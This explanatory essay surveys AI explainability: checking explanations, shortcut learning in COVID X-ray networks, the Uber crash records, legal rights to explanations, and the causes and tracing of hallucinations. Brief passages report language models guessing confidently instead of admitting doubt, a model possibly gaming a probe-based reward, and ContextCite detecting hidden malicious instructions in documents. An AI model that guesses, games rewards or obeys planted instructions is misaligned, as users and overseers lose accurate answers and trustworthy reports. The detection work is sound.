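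When an AI solves a maze, drawing its route lets people check the answer almost perfectly. Anyone can follow the line by eye, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the route is correct. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful, because the route works however the AI found it. A heatmap helps less with checking a diagnosis from a chest X-ray. It may highlight the lower part of a lung, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia or something else, which is about as much work as it would be without the heatmap. If the heatmap highlights a bone instead, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis but no easier way to find the right one.

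Some explanations of a bank model's loan decisions are easier to check than others. If the stated reason for a refusal is low income, a loan officer can check the applicant's payslip in seconds. If the reason is that the applicant resembles people who defaulted, the officer would need to study past loans.

This account fits much of the other evidence. Kim and colleagues' links let people quickly check Theta's answers, and checking the contradictory population figures took only simple arithmetic. An explanation of an LSAT answer points to a step in an argument, which readers can compare with the text. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to translate the words back into shapes.

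But the effort of checking doesn't fully explain how much explanations help. Cohen and colleagues took their expert LSAT explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, and the expert explanations helped much less than ChatGPT-5's, although people could check both against the same text. The maze experiments also made mistakes unusually easy to find, since every wrong route crossed a wall, whereas the reasons given for a wrong diagnosis may contain no obvious fault.

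### Explaining an unfavourable court ruling

People who receive a decision may be able to appeal, so they also have to judge whether it was wrong. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation.

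Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the effect on trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

This is a good result if the ruling was right, since it spares people the expense of a hopeless appeal. If the ruling was wrong, an appeal may be the only way to correct it. Suppose 20 of 100 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 60% to 45%, whether the ruling is right or wrong. The court would hear 12 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but also 3 fewer against wrong ones.

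An explanation that helped people find errors would affect these two groups differently. Someone who learned that the AI had counted a conviction they never had should become more likely to appeal. The reported figures don't separate right rulings from wrong ones, and they measure what people intended to do in an imagined case rather than what they did. A person can also feel respected by a court that has made a mistake. To find out whether explanations help people contest bad rulings, researchers would have to put errors in some cases and see whether people appealed those more often.

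## Do explanations prevent or repair harm in real use?

An appeal can correct a decision only after it has been made. Explanations might also help developers find a fault before they release a model, or investigators work out why an accident happened. The evidence differs between these uses, largely because developers and investigators can examine the system itself, while a refused applicant usually sees only what the bank chooses to send.

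### COVID-19 X-rays and the faults nobody found

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their 408 positive X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and their 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. A network could therefore score well just by recognising any consistent difference between the two sources.

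The networks did very well on new pictures from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish pictures also did badly on the first collection. These tests revealed a problem but not its cause. The researchers ruled out the networks' complexity, because simpler models had the same problem. They also ruled out Spanish positives with no visible signs of COVID-19, because the problem remained when they counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

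The researchers then made heatmaps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the pictures, or the edges of the image. The researchers also edited the pictures to test whether the networks relied on these features. This check was useful because, as later experiments with hospital tags showed, a heatmap can highlight a tag that doesn't affect the network's prediction. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative picture, the predictions shifted towards the class each marker usually appeared with, and significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of a picture, which changed the patient's apparent position, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

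Finally, the researchers trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. The generators changed the lungs in ways that matched real signs of the disease, so networks can learn those signs. But the generators also added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the images.

The case also shows that testing at another hospital can fail to reveal that a network relies on cues other than signs of disease, if those cues work at both hospitals. Suppose that both hospitals have equal numbers of positive and negative patients, and that men make up 60% of the positive patients and 40% of the negative ones. A network that labelled every man positive and every woman negative would be right 60% of the time at either hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's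 sex accurately in both collections, and that some differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. A developer who used only the Spanish test would have overestimated how much the networks relied on signs of the disease.

This is strong evidence that explanations can help find serious faults, as a readable rule did in the pneumonia and asthma case. But the researchers studied copies of published systems, so the experiment doesn't show that an explanation prevented harm in a hospital. They also had good reason to suspect the markers, because an earlier study had found that networks could use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia.

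Success stories like this one also leave out the faults that nobody found. A heatmap can highlight a marker but not a property of the whole picture, such as its sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that look for particular kinds of shortcut in a dataset. If a detector can separate positive from negative pictures better than chance, the dataset contains that kind of shortcut. The detectors found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. They found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had put together, but those collections could still contain kinds of shortcut that the detectors weren't built to find.

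Researchers can't calculate from published successes how many faults explanations miss, so they have to plant faults and count how many of them people find. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, people rarely rejected a faulty classifier unless someone had warned them.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, reconstructed the car's last seconds from its own records:

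| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None across the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
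| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

To explain the crash, investigators also had to know how the software used its labels. The wrong labels alone weren't a full explanation, since a car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's movement from its label and its earlier positions, but ignored the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lanes. The sensors had followed the woman for more than four seconds, but the software restarted its prediction each time her label changed.

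By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could no longer stop within the limits Uber had set. It could brake at no more than $a=7$ m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than $j=5$ m/s³, so it needed $t=a/j=1.4$ seconds to reach full braking. From a speed $v$, its stopping distance was

$$s=vt-\frac{jt^3}{6}+\frac{(v-jt^2/2)^2}{2a}$$

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and needed about 42 metres to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact, so it would have had enough room if it had predicted correctly. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed about 40 metres and had only about 22.

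The car could still have slowed down, but Uber had designed the software to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The records also contradicted the explanation of the human operator, who told investigators they had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system. The tablet's log showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television programme. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

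The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An explanation of the software's predictions would have left out most of this, as well as Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

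Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the simulated car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and didn't hit the woman. This supports the diagnosis but is weaker evidence about future safety, because the engineers already knew about this crash when they changed the software.

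### What investigators need on record

The NTSB's explanation came from recorded data and engineers' knowledge of the software, not from an input attribution or a model's account of itself. The records don't show what made the software switch between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Investigators could still identify a dangerous fault, because ignoring an object's earlier positions when its label changes is a mistake, whatever caused the change.

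A bank would need similar records to investigate a refusal by a language model:

| Record | Uber crash | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What the system received | Radar, lidar (laser) and camera data | The application, the full prompt and any documents the system retrieved |
| Exact system in use | Software version and braking limits | Model version, settings and approval threshold |
| Steps in between | Labels and predicted movements | Scores and any rules applied to them |
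| What people did | Video of the operator and the tablet's log | Who reviewed the case and what they changed |

Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host. If a bank used one version in spring and another in autumn, it may be unable to tell which one refused an applicant.

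They also point out that the organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A bank may rent a language model from one company, run it through another company's software and buy credit data from a third. Uber, by contrast, had developed the driving system, operated the car and collected the data, so it could give investigators a playback of the sensor readings. A bank would have to write access to its suppliers' records into its contracts before anything went wrong.

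Even with complete logs, engineers can't tell why a large model gave one answer rather than another. To investigate, they have to rerun the exact version that gave it. If the supplier has deleted that version, they can only test its replacement, which may behave differently.

### A phone contract worth €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had found her creditworthiness insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good, so she had an obvious reason to ask how she had failed the check.

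The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not legally binding. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided enough information. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU Court of Justice what the company must disclose.

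The Court answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

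Sending the customer the algorithm would not be enough. According to the legal commentary, the Court tied the right to its purpose, which is to let people give their side and contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be concise and intelligible enough for that. The customer might receive thousands of weights and still not know whether the company had confused her with someone else. A readable model might make compliance easier, since a list of three or four rules can be both the algorithm and an intelligible explanation.

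The Court's reference to what the company "actually applied" suggests that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. But a customer can't tell whether a plausible explanation is faithful, and may be less likely to appeal if the explanation makes the process seem fair, as in the study of imagined court rulings.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access. According to heise's *ECJ*, a German news report, Austria must therefore repeal or amend a provision of its data protection act.

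This helps customers, but they may still not see the details they would need to find a mistake. The Court interpreted the law and did not decide whether the refusal was right. The customer had to litigate for years to establish her right to an explanation for being refused a €10 contract, which is more than most people would do.

### Other rights to a reason

The GDPR's rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The EU's new consumer credit directive largely avoids this limit by covering any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, borrowers can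 ask for a clear explanation, human intervention, and a review of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so the credit directive applies to consumer loans instead.

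It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a rejected job applicant could argue that the right already applies. An employer could reply that the right depends on rules that have not yet taken effect.

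US lenders have a narrower duty, but it applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons. It can't just say that the applicant missed the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. Lenders generally list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to their credit limits.

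A lender that uses a black-box model needs a method for finding those reasons, and the method it chooses can change the list. In the loan example, the main reason was either the missed payment or the low income, depending on the baseline. Both lists would be correct, but the applicant would dispute or change different things depending on which one they received. Neither list would show how large a change would have reversed the decision.

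### Can a technical explanation overturn a decision?

Górski argues that technical explanations of credit decisions create a "regulatory fiction", in which a bank formally complies with the law but tells the customer nothing useful. A customer might learn that age contributed 40% to a refusal, but not how this figure relates to the bank's rules or what to do about it. In earlier research, Górski and a colleague showed lawyers passages in which software had marked the fragments most relevant to a model's classification. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the markings.

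Górski wants banks to justify their decisions instead. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of which neurons fired before the ruling. A judge can't settle a case just by saying that an expert witness decided it, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

Applicants would find a justification easier to answer than a list of weights, but it can hide the real cause. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, and the bank then writes a sound argument based on their debts. The refusal might be defensible on those grounds, but the bank would have no reason to notice that its model treats some neighbourhoods worse than others. Applicants therefore need a justification to judge whether the decision is acceptable, and regulators need a faithful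 explanation to check whether the stated grounds affected it.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars technical explanations of automated decisions and asked whether the explanations satisfied the GDPR. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers could not declare any of the methods compliant. The interviews took place too early to consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so the disagreement may have narrowed since.

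Part of the problem is that explanation methods often serve a purpose other than contesting a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. An applicant who thinks a refusal was wrong needs evidence against it, but advice to pay off a debt and apply again assumes that the refusal was right.

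Freiesleben and colleagues, who showed that popular explanation methods don't provide such evidence, suggest that banks also report how often equally good models disagree about an applicant. If a share $r$ of these models would refuse the application, then

$$\text{share of models that decide wrongly}\ge\min(r,\,1-r)$$

Suppose a bank trains 20 equally good models, and 14 refuse an applicant's loan while six approve it. If the applicant deserves the loan, 14 models are wrong, and if not, six are. At least 30% of the models therefore decide this case wrongly. The refusal may still be correct, but the disagreement is a good reason for the bank to have someone review the case.

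### Wrong data and officials who won't listen

Even a crude explanation of a bank's model can expose false information, such as a mistyped income, and lead to its correction. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reads the judgment as requiring an explanation that lets people check whether the data about them are accurate.

The applicant could also find this mistake in a plain list of the data the bank had used, without any explanation of the model. The stated reason is most useful when the list is long, because the applicant can use it to decide which entries to check first. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. The applicant could then enter the correct income and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the mistake didn't decide the outcome.

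Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this could reveal proprietary information and cost the bank money, but argue that without such access the right to contest a decision is effectively meaningless. Their proposal would most help people whose records are wrong. It would be less help to someone the model misjudges despite accurate data, because the same data would produce the same refusal. That person would need to submit further evidence to someone willing to consider it.

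In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums. Górski reports that opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and that officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and had no further insight into them. Parents had to prove that they had done nothing wrong without knowing what they were accused of. If the authority had told a parent that it suspected fraud because of a missing signature or an unreported change of income, the parent could have sent the document or corrected the figure.

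Giving parents reasons might not have been enough. If an official accepts the computer's result whatever a parent sends in, a better explanation only helps the parent see that the decision is wrong. The GDPR and the consumer credit directive therefore let people ask for human intervention as well as an explanation, but the person who intervenes must have the authority to reverse the decision and enough information to judge whether to do so.

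## Do explanations reduce false generated statements?

A language model's report on a disease or a historical figure may contain sixty claims, and the reader usually has no record to check them against, unlike an official who reviews a refused application and can compare the stated income with a payslip. Some of the claims may be *hallucinations*, false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. Explanations might help readers find hallucinations, or help developers train models that produce fewer of them.

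### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that it can learn from many examples, but nothing in a person's name indicates their birthday. If the text mentions someone's birthday only once, the model learns the format of a birthday without reliably learning that date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

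Their proof relies on the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They turn the model into a true-or-false classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability, and test it on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. Then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of true and false statements the model could plausibly write. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and is usually small after the first stage. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one. If the classifier is wrong 10%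 of the time and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 19%, of the model's statements are false.

The second stage should correct such errors, but developers compare models mainly on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a date earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. If a wrong answer instead cost $k$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would earn

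$$p-(1-p)k$$

With $k=1$, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing. They repeat this premise in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and add that, unlike one-off details, recurring regularities such as grammar don't cause unavoidable errors.

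*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other accounts of hallucination. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match every computable truth on all inputs. Other researchers blame training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. None of these accounts implies that a model must state a falsehood whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would be useless but would never hallucinate.

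### Passages that support a claim and passages that caused it

When a chatbot answers from documents, it can show the reader which passages it used. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that support a claim from passages that caused the model to write it. A citation normally points to a passage that supports the claim. But a model may misread a passage and write something the passage doesn't support, or cite a good source for a claim it would have made anyway.

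ContextCite looks for causes by removing parts of the documents:

1. Software splits the documents into sentences and selects a statement from the model's answer.
2. It removes a random set of sentences and measures how probable the same statement is without them. It repeats this with other random sets.
3. It fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, to predict the statement's probability from which sentences remain. The weight of each sentence is its score.

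The surrogate predicts the log-odds of the statement, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1 and log-odds can take any value. The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}-b-\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_{ji}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

where $p_j$ is the statement's probability in run $j$, $v_{ji}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ remained in that run and 0 if not, $w_i$ is the sentence's score and $b$ is a constant. The second term is the Lasso penalty, which pushes most scores to zero.

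Suppose a loan officer asks a model to summarise a customer's file, and the model writes that the customer has missed payments. Two sentences in the file affect this statement. Sentence A records that the bank sent the customer a routine payment reminder, and sentence B records that a previous tenant at the same address missed two payments.

| Sentences that remain | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
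|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 2 |
| A only | 27% | −1 |
| B only | 50% | 0 |
| Neither | 5% | −3 |

Adding A always raises the log-odds by 2 and adding B always raises them by 3, so A scores 2 and B scores 3 (the penalty would shrink both slightly). Both sentences helped cause the claim, but neither supports it, so a search for supporting passages would find nothing, which is a reason to doubt the claim. From the scores, the officer can also see that the model probably confused the customer with a previous tenant. If the model had written the claim from what it learned in training, no sentence should get a high score.

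Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method needs fewer runs than there are sentences. For a statement about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a good surrogate with 32 runs, although the source had 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same kind of surrogate to individual tokens.

Identifying the sentences that caused an answer can help a model check that answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answer 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They then gave it either the whole context or only the sentences ContextCite scored highest, and asked whether its answer followed. It was substantially better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when it saw only those sentences. Its answers also improved when it answered again using only the most relevant sentences. In a separate test, the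 researchers hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

These are good results for errors that come from the documents. They don't show that people would use the scores more effectively than ordinary citations. ContextCite also can't detect that a document is wrong. If a clerk mistakenly recorded a payment as missed, that entry would both cause and support the model's false statement.

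### Invented references

A model that writes references from memory may cite works that don't exist. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for scholarly references in four fields and looked up the 69,557 citations in three databases. The share that Naser could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models had no search tool, and most were cheaper or older than their makers' best models. The rates are somewhat too high because they count partial matches as invented, and 71 of the 75 partial matches checked were real.

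Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Every model invented more references when Naser asked for recent works than when he asked for foundational ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, since other texts have had less time to mention a recent paper. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time.

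Search tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten models and research agents gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, though some real pages also have no copy there. By this measure, 3% to 13% of addresses were invented. The rate was 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which cited 113 addresses per question, and 3.5% for OpenAI's research agent, which cited 41, so a long list of sources doesn't show that the sources are real.

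Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that checks whether an address works. The models could call it and correct their citations before they answered:

| Model | Dead addresses without the tool | Dead addresses with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of web addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept producing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program removes a large share of bad citations, but it doesn't explain anything about the model or check whether a working page supports the claim.

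Readers can't be relied on to notice invented references, even if they know the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers questioned a model about papers they had written. All ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers without help, but only one noticed invented citation details, because the model had got that expert's name wrong. After the researchers gave the experts a list of error types to look for, eight found invented citation details according to the study's table, though its text names only five of them.

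The experts always used the list on their second look at the answers, so part of the improvement may come from the extra time. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is old and fairly weak, and probably made more of these errors than current models do. But a list of errors gives experts a reason to read the page numbers in the citation of a paper they know well, which they would otherwise have little reason to do.

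### Tracing a false claim to the training data

If a false claim doesn't come from the prompt or a retrieved document, it may come from something the model learned in training. *Influence functions* estimate how the model would have changed if a particular document had been missing from its training data. Let $L(s)$ be the model's error on a statement $s$, which is low when the model finds the statement probable. Removing one document $z$ from $n$ training documents would change this error by approximately

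$$\Delta L(s)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(s)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives the direction in which the document pushed the weights during training. $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights, so its inverse converts that push into a change in the weights. The gradient $\nabla L(s)$ gives the effect of that change on the statement. A positive result means the model would assign the statement a lower probability if it had been trained without the document, so the document helped cause the statement.

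For example, suppose a model with a single weight learns to predict the average of 100 numbers, which is 3. Its error on a number $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3-y)^2$, with a gradient of $3-y$, and $H$ is 1. The gradients for the training number 12 and the number 5 are −9 and −2. Their product divided by 100 is 0.18, which estimates how much removing the 12 would raise the error on 5. Retraining without the 12 lowers the average to about 2.91 and raises the error on 5 by 0.186, close to the estimate.

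Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider influence functions impractical for language models with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens. Other methods try to reduce the computation. *TRAK* (2023) tests one of them on *fact tracing*, finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The test trains a model further on article abstracts, selects facts that the model gets right only afterwards, and scores the method on whether it finds abstracts that state those facts. This rewards finding abstracts that support a fact, which may not be the ones that caused the model to state it. An abstract about a different person could have taught the model to answer that type of question.

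The difference matters more for false claims. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai may not appear in any document. An influence function might return thousands of pages about other people's birthdays, each with a tiny effect. Those results could accurately explain how the model learned to produce dates, but they would not identify a page to remove or correct.

OLMoTrace looks for matching text instead of estimating influence. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developers have published all their training data, and searches 3.2 billion documents in five steps:

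1. It finds every passage in the model's answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the passages least likely to match by chance. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens, so long passages with rare words come first. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
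4. It merges passages that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the whole prompt and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the software has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then find a phrase the way a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the range left to search. This takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

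When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool showed web pages with the same words, which the user could open to judge their reliability. If a model repeats a myth, the search may find pages that contain it. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the pages as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A matching page can contain the same false claim, and the search can find no match for a true sentence because the model phrased it differently.

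Short matches can also make a false statement look well supported. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model's biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching passage ends with "she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". If the model had named the wrong contest, the first passage would still match, and the wrong name would probably match some other document.

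Small changes of wording can make OLMoTrace less likely to find the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code after changing the names of variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matches, and its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method's.

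### A false sense of knowing the name

Training data can show where a falsehood might have come from, but not why the model answered instead of declining. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for the reason inside Claude Haiku 3.5. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes their finding that the model declined unfamiliar questions by default. Internal features for familiar names switched this refusal off when they became active, sometimes wrongly.

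According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a review of Anthropic's paper, the name Michael Jordan activates these features, and Claude answers. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, may also be familiar enough to activate them, even if Claude lacks the fact the user wants. This turns off the refusal, and Claude produces a plausible answer. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and altered them to test their effect, though only with English text.

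This explanation is more specific than Kalai and colleagues' statistical one. It predicts that a model will invent more details about moderately well-known people than about complete strangers. But it explains only why the model decides to answer, not why it chose one false paper title over another or why it makes errors about people it knows well. Developers can't simply strengthen the refusal, because the model might then decline questions it can answer correctly.

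### Using probes as a reward

Training a model to make fewer false statements requires scoring many thousands of answers. People are too slow for this, and so is a second language model that looks up each claim on the web. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, published *Features as Rewards* in February 2026. The paper uses probes on the model's activations to score the answers instead.

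The researchers first had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in these answers as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes to predict the labels from Gemma's activations. The probes then took over most of the checking:

1. One probe finds the specific claims in Gemma's answer, such as a name or a date.
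2. A second probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the software asks Gemma to reconsider. Gemma can keep the claim, correct it or withdraw it, and writes several versions of its response.
4. Another probe scores each correction or withdrawal. The software multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance, and uses the result as the reward in reinforcement learning.

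For example, if a correction gets 0.8 from the probe, 0.9 for clarity and 1.0 for relevance, its reward is 0.72. Without the clarity and relevance ratings, Gemma might learn to write anything that got a high score from the probe.

On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Suppose the original model made 100 false claims. The reduction would consist of three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Fewer false claims |
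|---|---|
| Gemma makes fewer false claims after training | 10 |
| Corrections in the text make Gemma more accurate in what it writes next | 35 |
| Gemma corrects or withdraws false claims | 13 |
| **Total** | **58** |

Training alone therefore reduced false claims in Gemma's ordinary answers by only 10%. The rest of the reduction requires running the probes while people use the model, and reaching 58% also requires generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. Much of the largest part of the reduction doesn't depend on training either. When the researchers inserted corrections written by the untrained model, it made 24.9% fewer false claims in the text that followed. This may be because a corrected date can't cause errors about later events, or because the model answers more cautiously after a visible correction.

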